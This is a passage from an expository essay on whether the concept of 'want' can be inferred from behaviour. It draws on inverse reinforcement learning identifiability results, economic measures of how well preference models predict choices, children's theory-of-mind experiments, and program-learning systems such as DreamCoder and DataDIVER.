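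In Byrnes's proposal, the observer first builds a model that predicts people without using the word "want". Someone then supplies labelled examples, such as "this person wants to take a walk" and "this person wants to be accepted". The observer looks for what the examples of each want have in common and, after seeing enough different wants, forms the general concept of wanting. The result depends less on which patterns the observer finds simple as the number of examples grows.

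This is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems, because the labels contain information that the unlabelled behaviour doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann call this extra information a normative assumption, which is an assumption about which utility functions are likely or what counts as roughly rational. They argue that people must share such assumptions, since people often agree about what others want and when those others are being irrational.

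The labels could quickly outweigh a difference in length. Suppose the sensible pair is 26 bits longer than a rival that reverses her wants, and that people's statements about her wants agree with the sensible pair 90% of the time and with the rival 10% of the time. Each statement then favours the sensible pair by about 2.5 bits on average, so eleven statements are typically enough to make up the difference.

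One commenter in the debate with Kokotajlo suggested that people's own remarks, such as "if I was more rational, I would be exercising right now", should rule out the degenerate pairs. But this works only if the observer assumes that such remarks report the speaker's utility function. Armstrong replied that speaking is also behaviour, and that an observer needs some assumption about when people are telling the truth. A degenerate account of a speaker can predict that she will say she wants to exercise without implying that she wants to.

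*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) turns a similar idea into a method for machine learning. Because behaviour alone doesn't determine a utility function, the method adds records of behaviour on tasks where the utility function is known or someone can label it. A program can use these records to learn how people with a given utility function behave, or to learn directly how to infer a utility function from behaviour. Its inferences on new tasks depend on people making the same kinds of mistakes there.

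### If the planner is known

Most theorems about inferring utility functions assume that the observer knows the planner. A common choice is the noisy planner from the earlier example, with expected utility replaced by Q, the act's immediate score plus the discounted value of what follows. For two acts a and b in situation s, this gives

ln [π(a | s) / π(b | s)] = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b).

If the woman goes to the café on 95% of evenings, going there must be worth about 2.9 points more to her than going to the station. The observer learns this difference but not the value of either act. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that someone who always picks the best act reveals even less, because her choices show which act is best but not by how much.

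The differences in Q don't determine the utility function either. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the general formula for alternatives that fit equally well. Take any function h that assigns a number to each situation, and let β be the discount factor, which reduces the value of each later step. Then

u′(s, a) = u(s, a) + β · E[h(s′)] − h(s)

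implies the same behaviour as u, where E[h(s′)] is the expected value of h in the next situation. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that these are essentially the only alternatives, provided the discount factor and the way acts lead to new situations stay fixed. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general sets of situations and acts.

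For example, suppose β = 0.9 and the woman gets 10 points for drinking coffee, one step after she enters the café, and 5 for taking the train. Entering the café is worth 9, so she usually goes there. Now let h be 10 inside the café and 0 everywhere else. The new utility function gives her 9 points for walking through the door, nothing for drinking the coffee, and −10 for leaving without drinking it. Both functions imply exactly the same behaviour, even though under the new one she enjoys entering the café rather than drinking the coffee.

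If someone locks the café, the two functions make different predictions. The original one gives her nothing for trying a locked door, so it predicts that she will usually go to the station. The new one still gives her 9 points every time she tries the door, so it predicts that she will keep trying. A utility function can therefore fit all her past behaviour perfectly and still make wrong predictions when her surroundings change. People often infer preferences to predict behaviour after such a change. Rawat and Rust mention Denmark, which has taxed new cars heavily for so long that past behaviour offers little direct evidence of what a lower tax would do, so economists estimated car buyers' preferences to predict its effect.

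Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that an observer can recover the utility function of this kind of noisy planner, up to a constant, by seeing the same person under two different discount factors or in two sufficiently different environments. A locked café and an open one might be different enough to show whether the person wants the coffee or the door. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that two environments aren't enough if suitable functions like h can produce the same alternative utility function in both, because the behaviour then fits the alternative as well as the original.

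An observer who can't vary the environment can add assumptions instead. Economists often assume the value of one act in each situation, such as doing nothing, and calculate the other values from it. Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumed values are wrong, the model will still fit past behaviour perfectly but may give wrong predictions about new conditions. They also report that some predictions are the same for every utility function that fits the behaviour. Sometimes it is safer to assume the utility function and infer the beliefs. One study did this with professional tennis players, assuming they wanted to win the game and inferring how they thought serve direction affected their chances.

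Games between two players raise a similar problem. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) finds that an observer who sees only one fixed pair of strategies may be unable to recover a player's exact utility function. It therefore aims only for a utility function that leads to approximately the same responses to the other player's strategies. Even this can be impossible if the observer sees too little.

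None of these theorems answers Armstrong and Mindermann, because the theorems all assume the planner is known. Cao and colleagues need a second environment because a policy in one environment gives incomplete information. Armstrong and Mindermann start with a policy that covers every situation, but the planner is still unknown.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that if the assumed planner is wrong, the method still gives a well-defined utility function, but it may not be the person's own. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) derive exact conditions for three standard planners on how far real behaviour can depart from the planner before the inferred utility function becomes wrong. They don't expect anyone to build a completely accurate model of how people turn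 preferences into behaviour, except perhaps in very narrow settings. But they cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong planner led to large errors in the inferred utility function, and a more accurate planner reduced those errors.

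## How well do preference models predict human choices?

If a preference model could fit any set of choices, its good fit to past choices is little evidence that it will predict future ones. Economists have measured both fit and flexibility for models of shopping, gambling and simple games.

### Household spending

A household contradicts its own revealed preferences if it buys one basket of goods when it could have afforded a second, and later buys the second when it could have afforded the first.

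Suppose a household spends €12 a week on coffee and tea. In week 1 a coffee costs €2 and a tea €1, and in week 2 the prices are reversed. The household buys 5 coffees and 2 teas in week 1, then 2 coffees and 5 teas in week 2. Each basket cost €12 when the household bought it and would have cost €9 in the other week, so each week the household passed up the other basket even though it was €3 cheaper. No utility function that rises with more coffee and tea can explain both choices.

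A household is unlikely to contradict itself this way by chance, because it would have to spend more than €8 of its €12 on the more expensive drink in both weeks. If it divided its money at random, it would spend that much in any given week one time in three, and in both weeks one time in nine. So a household with no preferences would pass the test 89% of the time.

The economist Reinhard Selten proposed a measure that corrects for this,

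m = r − a,

where r is the share of observations that fit the theory and a, the "area", is the share of possible observations that would have fitted it. If 95 of 100 households pass the coffee test, m is 0.95 − 0.89 = 0.06. As Cueva (2026) explains in *Theory as Data Compression*, Selten rejected the ratio r/a because the theory with the best ratio predicts only the single most common outcome.

The area a depends on the data as well as the theory. If the household has €30 to spend in week 2, nothing it buys for that money would have been affordable in week 1, so it can't contradict itself. Every household passes, so a is 1 and m is 0. Ten drinks make 45 pairs, and only about one in ten million possible patterns of choice between them fits a ranking. If all 45 of someone's choices fit one, the same theory scores almost 1.

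Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, applied Selten's measure to a household panel, which their 2010 working paper describes as a large, nationally representative survey of Spanish consumers. They found that using the measure can radically change conclusions about how well the theory performs, because a theory can have a high pass rate but little predictive success. In the coffee test, a forecaster who expects 95% of households to be consistent and treats all consistent pairs of baskets as equally likely saves about 0.03 bits per household compared with guessing. She would need to forecast about 9,000 households to save as many bits as a 300-bit definition of "want" uses.

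### What people would pay for a lottery

Researchers can get more revealing choices in the laboratory. Bruhin and colleagues (2010) asked 179 students in Zurich to state the sure payment they considered as good as each of 50 lotteries with two possible outcomes. Half the lotteries involved gains and half involved losses, and the students gave 8,906 answers in total.

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, used these answers to measure a model's "completeness", the share of the possible reduction in error that it achieves:

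completeness = (E_baseline − E_model) / (E_baseline − E_best).

E is the average squared error on answers the researchers held back while fitting the model. The best predictor is a lookup table with the average answer to each lottery. Even the table has some error, because people give different answers to the same lottery.

| Predictor | Average squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value (baseline) | 103.81 | 0% |
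| Expected utility | 99.67 | 11% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Lookup table | 65.58 | 100% |

The baseline predicts that people value a lottery at its average payout. Expected utility replaces each prize z with a score z^α, so an extra franc can matter less when the prize is already large. Cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, also replaces each probability p with a weight

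w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

With the best-fitting values (δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.525), a 5% chance counts as about 10% and a 95% chance as about 70%. The utility function stayed almost straight (α = 1.02 for gains), so nearly all the improvement came from modeling how people treat probabilities, which is part of the planner, rather than from a better account of what they want.

The baseline already assumes that people want money and prefer lotteries that pay more on average. Completeness measures only what a model adds to that baseline, so the 11% doesn't include what those assumed preferences already predict.

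Preferences can also predict well without any fitted numbers. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues analysed 16,660 choices in 359 games in which two players each pick one of three actions and a table gives their payoffs. Their model of how deeply players reason about each other in practice always predicted the action with the highest average payoff against an opponent who picks at random. This prediction was wrong 49% of the time, compared with 67% for guessing and 41% for a lookup table of the most common action in each game, so it achieved 68% of the table's improvement over guessing. In 175 games where one action had a much higher average payoff than the others, the prediction was wrong 28% of the time and the table 27%.

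Each entry in the lookup table names one of three actions, which takes 1.58 bits. If each predictor gives its chosen action a probability equal to its overall success rate, the table saves about 0.10 bits more per choice than the preference rule does. An entry therefore saves more bits than it takes up after about 15 choices in the same game. The data contain 46 choices per game on average, so the table gives the shorter description. With fewer than 15 choices per game, the preference rule would be shorter for a forecaster who already has the concept of wanting. Only the preference rule can predict choices in a new game.

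### Could the model have fitted anything?

Prospect theory might be 95% complete because it describes people accurately or because it is very flexible. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (Fudenberg, Gao and Liang) tests this by fitting the theory to randomly generated answers. Each answer had to lie between the lottery's two prizes and had to rise if either prize or the chance of the larger one rose. A model's "restrictiveness" is its average error on such data, with its parameters chosen to fit as well as possible, divided by the error of the expected-value baseline. Restrictiveness is 0 for a model that fits all such data perfectly and 1 for a model that does no better than the baseline.

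Restrictiveness takes near misses into account, while Selten's area counts only exact fits. Suppose the data are two numbers between 0 and 1. One model allows only pairs in which the second number is larger than the first. Another divides the square of possible pairs into a fine grid and allows every other cell. Both allow half of all possible pairs, so they have the same area. But every possible pair is close to one that the grid model allows, so its restrictiveness is only 0.02, compared with 0.30 for the first model.

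On the 25 lotteries with gains, prospect theory has a restrictiveness of 0.28 and a completeness of 95%. It would have fitted most sensible-looking data fairly well, but it fits people's real choices better. Disappointment aversion, another model, gives extra weight to outcomes worse than the sure payment. It has a restrictiveness of 0.47 and a completeness of 27%. Expected utility is the special case in which that extra weight is zero, so apart from sampling error, its completeness is at most 27% and its restrictiveness is at least 0.47.

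In a draft of the same paper, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020) gave separate figures for expected utility and for simpler versions of prospect theory. They suggested combining the two measures by subtracting a model's relative error on real data (1 minus completeness) from its relative error on invented data (restrictiveness), much as Selten subtracts area from hits. The last column of this table does that:

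| Model | Completeness | Restrictiveness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory (α, γ, δ) | 95% | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Probability weights only (γ, δ) | 91% | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Utility curve and one weight (α, γ) | 84% | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Expected utility (α) | 18% | 0.81 | −0.01 |

Expected utility fits the real answers no better than it fits invented ones. The version with only probability weights is the best, because adding a utility curve improves completeness by only four points and makes the model much more flexible. The expected-utility figures in both drafts are provisional because the drafts used the utility score itself as the predicted payment, while the published version converts the score back into money.

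### Flexible predictors

Machine-learning programs can predict choices without assuming that people have preferences, so comparing them with preference models shows how much that assumption helps or hurts prediction. In *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026) compared several such programs with prospect theory on 4,459 answers to the gain lotteries. They defined 100% completeness as the performance of TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on huge numbers of artificial tables. The language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote prediction programs that were 98.8% complete when it couldn't run code and 98.9% when it could. A version of prospect theory with only two parameters, α and γ, came close to these scores.

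The researchers also gave each method 100 invented examples. Two-parameter prospect theory had a restrictiveness of 0.58, Claude without code 0.33, Claude with code 0.025 and TabPFN 0.014. The flexible methods could have learned almost any sensible pattern, yet they predicted real people's choices hardly better than a two-parameter formula. Two automated searches through machine-learning models were also more flexible than full prospect theory but only 92% and 74% complete. Restrictiveness scores depend on how the researchers invent the data. Full prospect theory scored 0.12 here, less than half its earlier figure.

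For the real answers, Claude always chose a formula that used a utility function with weighted probabilities, whether or not it could run code. For invented answers, the version that could run code chose such a formula in only 10% of cases. This suggests that preferences with weighted probabilities describe human answers better than they describe arbitrary ones. But the human answers and the literature on prospect theory are both public, so Claude may have known what to look for.

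An explicit preference formula helps most when examples are few. With 50 invented examples, full prospect theory had a relative error of 0.127 and one of the automated searches had an error of 0.132. With 200 examples, the search's error fell to 0.039, while prospect theory's was still 0.123 because its formula couldn't fit the data any more closely. TabPFN's error was 0.018 with 50 examples, so training on other tables can make up for a small sample without a preference formula.

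Preference models did less well at predicting the market shares of breakfast cereals. Both Claude with code and a pretrained network like TabPFN were more complete than three standard models in which shoppers maximise utility. The comparison was somewhat unfair, because the flexible methods could also account for individual products' popularity in ways the preference models left out.

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) present a single model meant to predict human behaviour in many kinds of experiment. It is the language model Llama 3.1 70B, further trained on a collection of psychological experiments called Psych-101. Binz and colleagues see it as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) reports that Centaur predicts participants' decisions well and that its internal states come to match human data more closely during training,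 but raises theoretical objections to reading its predictive success as evidence of human-like mechanisms.

Someone starting from a minimal language would also need an extremely long description to specify Centaur. It has 70 billion weights, so even at one bit per weight, it would have to save one bit more than a preference model on each of 70 billion choices to make up for its length. An observer who already has Llama would need far fewer bits, because the further training adds comparatively few new weights. It is also unclear whether Centaur is a rival to "want" in the way that a habit table is. Llama learned from human writing, which is full of talk about what people want, and Centaur may use the concept when it predicts their choices.

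### New settings

The woman in the worked example needed a new habit table for every room, while her goal carried over. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022) tests whether models of real choices carry over in a similar way, by fitting them to data from some domains and measuring their errors in another. Flexible machine-learning models usually predict better than expected utility and prospect theory within a domain, but the two economic models predict better in a new one. The paper suggests that the flexible models did worse on lotteries with different features because they missed structure that the domains share.

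High completeness on one set of lotteries doesn't guarantee good predictions on another. A lookup table, for example, is 100% complete by definition on the lotteries it contains and useless on any other. Expected utility has low completeness because it captures little of the variation within one set of lotteries, but what it does capture is more likely to hold elsewhere. The transfer result concerns particular machine-learning methods, though, and doesn't show that every predictor without a preference formula will fail in new settings. A network trained on a wide enough range of settings might learn the shared structure.

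### Converting fit into bits

Selten's measure, completeness and restrictiveness don't account for how long it takes to state a theory. A list of the average answers to each of the 25 gain lotteries, treated as a theory, would be 100% complete because it copies the data, and very restrictive because it allows only one answer per lottery. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026), which extends restrictiveness to theories that assign probabilities to parameter values, notes that a theory with a single fixed prediction is maximally restrictive whatever its formula. Economists would reject the list because someone wrote it after seeing the answers. Description length penalises the list regardless of when it was written, because it takes 200 bits at 8 bits per entry.

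We can make a rough comparison in bits for the full set of 50 lotteries. If people's errors follow a bell curve of the same width for every lottery, a model with average squared error E saves

½ log₂(103.81 / E)

bits per answer compared with the expected-value baseline. Over 8,906 answers, that comes to about 260 bits for expected utility, 2,780 for prospect theory and 2,950 for the lookup table. But the table contains 50 numbers and prospect theory, with separate utility curves for gains and losses, only four. At 8 bits per number, the table takes 400 bits and the parameters 32. Prospect theory then gives the shorter description by about 190 bits, provided that its formulas take fewer bits than that to define.

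Cueva builds a more careful measure from the principle of minimum description length, which favours the model that compresses the data most. The measure is the log loss of the model's best fit plus a penalty for flexibility. To calculate the penalty, we take every data set that could have occurred, find the highest probability the model can give it with any choice of parameters, add up these probabilities and take the logarithm. A model that can fit many different data sets well therefore gets a large penalty.

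Counting parameters can give a very different result. Cueva simulated people pricing 50 lotteries, some with a curved utility function and others with a straight one and distorted probabilities. Both models have two parameters, but Cueva's measure gives the first a penalty of 2.7 bits and the second 7.4. When the simulated people had curved utility functions, Akaike's criterion, which counts parameters, picked the correct model in only 48% of data sets. In the rest, it attributed the effects of curved utility to distorted probabilities. Testing the models on held-back answers identified the correct one in 68% of data sets, and Cueva's measure did so in 99%.

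Cueva also uses data from Miettinen and colleagues (2020), in which 96 people played a game where each player can cooperate or defect and one moves first. Everyone chose in advance what to do when moving first, how to answer cooperation and how to answer defection. This makes eight possible plans, so recording someone's plan takes 3 bits. The best of five preference models was Homo Moralis, in which people give some weight to what would happen if everyone acted as they do. It allows three of the eight plans, and 55% of the participants chose one of those, which gives it a respectable score of 0.18 on Selten's measure. As a code, however, it takes 3.2 bits per person, more than recording the plan directly. With a noisy planner, it takes 2.68 bits per person, which saves about 31 bits over all 96 people compared with recording their plans directly.

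A simple tally does better still. It ignores the payoffs and predicts each person's plan from how often earlier people chose it, using the learning rule from the device side of the grid experiment. It needs about 237 bits for the whole record, compared with 257 for Homo Moralis and 288 for recording the plans. The tally learns from one person to the next, while Cueva's code starts afresh with each, and this advantage has nothing to do with preferences. A preference model that learned how common each degree of moral concern is might do as well.

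Homo Moralis saves 31 bits before counting the length of its formula, which Cueva's penalty leaves out because it measures only how many data sets a model can fit. But in a game with different payoffs, the forecaster would have to start a new tally, while the formula could stay the same.

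## Do learners form such concepts from simpler parts?

Homo Moralis and prospect theory are formulas that economists wrote and then tested. A learner without such a formula has to find one first. The log-odds rule gives the point at which a concept is worth having, but a child or a computer may reach that point without thinking of the concept. Psychologists have studied how children's ideas about other minds change as they grow, and computer scientists have built programs that add new concepts to their own languages.

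### Sally's toy

In the standard test of whether a child understands false beliefs, Sally puts her toy in a basket and goes out. While she is away, someone moves it to a box. The experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for it. Children usually choose the box, where the toy really is, until around age four, when they begin to choose the basket.

Goodman, Baker and colleagues' *Intuitive Theories of Mind* (2006) treats this change as a switch between two theories. In the copy theory, people's beliefs always match the world. In the perspective theory, Sally's belief matches the world if she saw what happened. If she didn't, she keeps her old belief unless something outside the story changes her mind, such as her sister telling her about the move, which has a small probability γ. Both theories also include a desire. Sally wants her toy with probability 1 − ε, and if she does, she goes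 where she believes it is. If she wants something else, she is equally likely to go to either place.

The probability that she looks in the box is then

1 − ε/2 on the copy theory, and

(1 − ε)γ + ε/2 on the perspective theory.

In the simulations, ε starts with an average of 1/11 and γ with an average of 1/6. The copy theory therefore gives a 95% probability that Sally will go to the box, and the perspective theory gives 20%. A wrong prediction counts more heavily against the copy theory, which loses 4.5 bits if Sally goes to the basket, while the perspective theory loses only 2.3 bits if she goes to the box. A child with either theory can explain the surprise by supposing that Sally didn't want her toy, but only a child with the perspective theory can also suppose that someone told Sally where it was.

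The perspective theory is also penalized, because it has an extra adjustable number, γ. A learner who doesn't know γ has to average over all its possible values, and many of them predict the data badly. This penalty is called the Bayesian Occam's razor, and it works much like Cueva's penalty for flexible models.

Goodman and colleagues simulated a child's experience in batches of 27 observations. In 20 of them, someone sees an object move and looks in the new place. In six, the person doesn't see it move but looks in the new place anyway, because parents often seem to know things they haven't seen. The person looks in the old place in only one observation.

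We can calculate the odds from these figures if we assume both theories start out equally probable. The odds favour the copy theory by about 20 to 1 after one batch and by 2 to 1 after five. The perspective theory becomes the more probable one in the sixth batch, after roughly 150 observations, and its advantage then grows by nearly 2 bits per batch. A child who keeps the simpler theory after a few failed predictions may therefore be reasoning well.

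In the simulation's data, though, people who hadn't seen the object move still looked in the new place six times out of seven. A learner who estimated γ from these data would expect Sally to do the same, and so would fail the test despite having the better theory. To pass, the learner has to reset γ to its low starting value for Sally. Children might do this if they don't expect a girl in a story to be as well informed as their parents, but the model doesn't include that distinction.

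The researchers also tested 49 children aged three and four with two picture books. In one, the main character looked where she had left her toy. In the other, which they called the psychic story, the main character went straight to the new place, although he had not seen the move. The children predicted each ending before they saw it. Four failed a memory check. Of the other 45, 15 predicted the new place both times, 20 predicted the old place both times, and ten changed their prediction.

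All ten changed from the new place to the old one, and only after the first story had proved them wrong. No child changed in the other direction, even after the psychic story. We would expect this if surprises count more heavily against the copy theory. The ten were also slightly older than the children who always predicted the new place, so they may already have been close to switching. The children's explanations also fitted the two theories. One child who held the copy theory explained the basket by saying "that's where she wants to look". Another, who held the perspective theory, thought the boy in the psychic story had heard his sister.

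These results support the idea that children accept a more complex theory when the data justify the added complexity. But the model only compares two theories that the researchers supplied, and both already contain beliefs and desires. Leslie (2000) similarly distinguishes having the concept of belief from developing opinions about what makes beliefs false.

The age of four may also be misleading. Perner and Roessler (2012), in *From infants' to children's appreciation of belief*, report growing evidence that infants are already sensitive to false beliefs. They think infants have unconscious knowledge of regularities in behaviour, and that children only start to explicitly consider another person's reasons at about four. If so, children begin with something closer to a list of reactions, as Povinelli and Vonk suspected of chimpanzees.

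### Broccoli and crackers

Children learn earlier that other people's wants can differ from their own. In a 1997 experiment by Betty Repacholi and Alison Gopnik, an adult showed pleasure at raw broccoli and disgust at crackers, then held out a hand and asked for some food. Seven of eight 14-month-olds offered the crackers, which children that age usually prefer. Among 18-month-olds, 18 of 26 offered the broccoli.

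*The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) explains this change in much the same way as the switch in beliefs. The theory that everyone has the same preferences is simpler than the theory that each person has their own. In the earlier example of the rooms, every new person's goal added 10 bits to the description. A child who assumes that everyone shares her preferences saves those bits, until other people's choices differ from hers so often that describing the exceptions takes more bits than describing each person's preferences.

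In the simulation, a child observes her own choices ten times as often as those of a parent or sibling, whose tastes are similar but not identical. At first she can't distinguish real differences in taste from noise, so she favors the simpler theory that everyone has the same tastes. With more observations the differences become reliable, and she becomes more likely to offer the broccoli.

The simulation predicted that children would first become more likely to offer crackers and only later less likely, but the experiment showed no sign of this. Giving the simpler theory a prior probability of 90% brought the predictions closer to the children's choices, but this is an extra assumption. Lucas and colleagues suggest that following the same children over time could test the original prediction instead.

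Other experiments suggest that children judge the strength of evidence about preferences sensibly. Tamar Kushnir and colleagues showed three- and four-year-olds a puppet squirrel that took five red discs from a box of toys. In one condition the box held only red discs, so his choices were no evidence of what he liked. In the second, half the toys were red discs, and a squirrel with no preference would pick five in a row about one time in 32, which is 5 bits of evidence. In the third, only 18% were red discs, and he would do so about one time in 5,300, or 12 bits. The children then chose a toy for him, twice. On average they chose a red disc 0.96, 1.29 and 1.67 times out of two in the three conditions, respectively.

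Even 16-month-olds took into account what else was available. Ma and Xu showed them an adult who took a boring toy from a box six times. Later, 44% of the infants offered the adult a boring toy if the box had contained mostly exciting ones, compared with 9% if it had contained only boring ones. Four-year-olds also considered how consistent someone's choices were. One puppet chose toy A over toy C five times out of five, and toy B over toy C seven times out of ten. Although the puppet had chosen B more often, 86% of the children inferred that it preferred A.

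These predictions come from the noisy planner described earlier, with a utility function that adds up scores for an object's features. The simulated child therefore starts with a planner and a utility function, and only has to learn the scores. Real children of this age may start with something similar, since Lucas and colleagues note that even infants understand that people's actions are directed at goals. None of these studies shows how a child without the concept of wanting could acquire it.

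### A program that extends its own language

Researchers can control exactly which concepts a learner starts with if the learner is a computer program. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that starts with a few basic operations and builds a library of new ones. The system receives a set of tasks, each usually defined by a few inputs and their correct outputs. It searches for short programs that solve the tasks and keeps up to five for each. It then adds code that these programs share to the library as new routines. Finally, it trains a neural network to guess which routines a task will need, partly on problems that the system generates itself. It repeats these steps many times.

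The rule for adding a routine is the arithmetic of abbreviation. When the solutions either work or don't, DreamCoder looks for the library that minimises

length of the library + total length of the solutions, rewritten with that library.

Finding what programs share is difficult because they can do similar things in different ways. DreamCoder therefore rewrites each solution in many equivalent forms. Given a program that doubles every number in a list and another that subtracts one from every number, it considers about 10¹⁴ rewritings. It stores these compactly enough to search them in minutes, and finds that the two programs share a part called map, which applies any given function to every item in a list.

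A library also makes hard programs easier to find. After six rounds of learning, DreamCoder took less than ten minutes to find a program of five function calls that sorts a list of numbers. Written in the original operations, the same program has 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search would take more than 10⁷² years to find it. Each new routine lets the search find longer programs, so building a library is one way around the problem of a computer that can test a trillion programs but never reaches the 310-bit "want" program.

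In the experiment closest to a minimal language, DreamCoder started with a small part of the 1959 version of the programming language Lisp. It could take the first item from a list, take the rest, add an item to the front, and use a few other basic operations. It also had the Y combinator, which lets a function call itself. The researchers gave it 20 exercises like those in beginners' programming classes.

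It solved all 20. It first built a routine called fold, which combines the items in a list into one result, and then unfold, which builds a list from a starting value. It used these two to define the rest of its library, including map and a routine that finds the length of a list. This took about five days on 64 processors, or roughly a year of processor time.

With a richer starting language that included map, fold and arithmetic, DreamCoder learned 93% of a set of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from numerical examples. It first built vector operations, such as adding vectors and finding their lengths, and then found a general form for inverse-square laws, which it used for both gravity and the force between electric charges.

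In a separate set of list exercises, DreamCoder learned a routine that finds the largest number in a list. This resembles a small part of "want", because a planner has to find the act with the highest score. But none of the exercises involved an agent, and the routine doesn't connect scores with anyone's behaviour.

DreamCoder might not learn "want" from records of behaviour alone. Suppose each task is to predict the woman's moves in one room, where a habit table is much shorter than the "want" program. DreamCoder solves tasks separately and keeps only the best few solutions to each, so it would probably keep the tables. It also rewrites programs by only a few steps, which are unlikely to turn a table of moves into a planner. A library learner could therefore miss a concept that would shorten its description of all the rooms together. It might do better if it first trained on simpler tasks,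 such as finding the shortest route through a maze.

Ellis and colleagues think learning programs should start with more than this, because children begin life with some knowledge of objects, agents and space. A program given similar resources could more quickly learn what people want, but its designers would already have put much of the recognition rule into its starting language.

### Concepts from combinators

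The psychologist Steven Piantadosi has proposed a way to build concepts from even simpler parts, the operators of combinatory logic. In his approach, a learner starts with facts about symbols that have no meaning yet, such as "true or false gives true". The learner then looks for simple combinations of operators that make these facts hold when a computer evaluates them.

For example, let "true" be K, as before, and let "false" be S K, which returns the second of two inputs. Let "or" be the function that applies its first input to itself. "True or y" then becomes K K y, which reduces to K, or "true". "False or y" becomes S K (S K) y, which reduces to y. Both results are correct, even though neither S nor K has anything to do with truth.

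This is close to Lewis's way of defining mental terms, with the facts in place of his platitudes. A learner could in principle search in the same way for combinators that fit a theory of believing and wanting, but it would still need that theory and a way to connect its symbols to people's movements. Finding "or" is much easier because everything the symbol has to do can be stated in a few lines.

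Experiments also suggest that whether people learn a concept depends partly on what they learn first. Zhao, Lucas and Bramley (2024) asked people to work out a two-part rule from examples, and varied the order of the examples. People who could learn one part first and then build on it were more likely to find the whole rule than people who saw the same examples in a less helpful order. The researchers explain this with a model that stores earlier discoveries and reuses them as single pieces.

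An ideal learner who considers every rule would reach the same probabilities in either order, since the total evidence is the same. A learner who can search only some of the rules might not, because finding a useful piece early can make the full rule easier to find. A child's chances of finding a complicated concept may therefore depend on how much data she has and which simpler concepts she learned first.

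### Programs that predict choices

Researchers have also searched for short programs that predict what people and animals choose, which DreamCoder's tasks did not involve. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write and revise such programs, and an evolutionary search to keep the ones that predicted best. They used data from three species learning which options gave rewards, and for each species the search found programs that outperformed the best existing models.

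In *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026) added a preference for simplicity. Their system, DataDIVER, first searches for the programs that best predict choices, then simplifies them, rejecting any version whose predictive performance falls below a set level. They applied it to five datasets of choices by humans, monkeys, rats and fruit flies.

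DataDIVER's measure of complexity starts from a quantity close to description length,

number of symbols in the program × log₂(number of different symbols).

This is the number of bits needed to write the program if every symbol takes the same number of bits. The full measure multiplies this number by an estimate of how hard the program is to understand. The measure doesn't count the length of Python itself, the language the programs are written in, so it doesn't give the length in a minimal language.

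Of the 58 programs tested, 54 predicted the choices of new subjects significantly better than models written by experts. The most heavily simplified programs were on average 59% as complex as the experts' models, so better prediction didn't always require a more complicated program.

The programs do contain variables that act as values. In the human experiment, people repeatedly chose one of four keys and received between 1 and 100 points. A typical program stores a value for each key and gives keys with higher values a higher probability of being chosen. After each choice, it sets the chosen key's value to the number of points received and moves the other values towards the recent average. This implies that a large reward makes people more likely to repeat a choice on the next trial, but that rewards from earlier trials make them more likely to switch. Kasenberg and colleagues found this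 pattern in the data.

These values help with prediction, as thirst did in Miller's example, because they connect many past rewards to the next choice. But unlike a utility function, which scores outcomes, they score acts. A program that assigns a high value to the left-hand port can predict that a rat will go there without representing that the rat wants water.

One rat experiment comes closer to the distinction between acts and outcomes. Each choice made one of two intermediate outcomes more likely, and the reward depended on that outcome. The programs usually included values calculated from each choice's likely outcome and values learned directly for the choices. The researchers could usually remove the directly learned values with little or no loss of accuracy. In this task, the better predictions came from something like a planner that scores outcomes and works out which act leads to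 them.

Some variables are harder to classify. In the monkey data, eight of nine programs tracked the novelty of a picture separately from the reward it gave. This could mean that monkeys want to see new pictures, or that they tend to choose new pictures whether or not they want to see them. A good fit to the choices doesn't show which is right, as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies.

The programs' use of values is also weaker evidence than it might seem. The language model had learned from a great deal of human writing and used names from the scientific literature, such as "q-values" and "learning rate". Some prompts told it to add ideas common in the literature. The data also labelled one input as the reward, so the search did not have to identify what the animals were seeking.

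Other researchers have searched for choice models in related ways. *Generating Computational Cognitive Models Using Large Language Models* (Rmus, 2025) reports that models written by language models match or outperform the best in the literature, and includes checks on whether the language models had already seen the data. *Data-driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning in humans* (LaFollette, Yuval and colleagues, 2025) describes a nonlinear rule for how people learn from rewards, found by searching for equations. Like the programs of Kasenberg and colleagues, these models can show which variables help to predict choices, but they can't show that a learner with no notion of reward would invent one.

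None of these program learners has built "want" from logical primitives. DreamCoder, which started with very little built in, was not given behaviour to predict. DataDIVER predicted behaviour, but it started with a language model that already contained information about values.

### Simple to state but hard to learn

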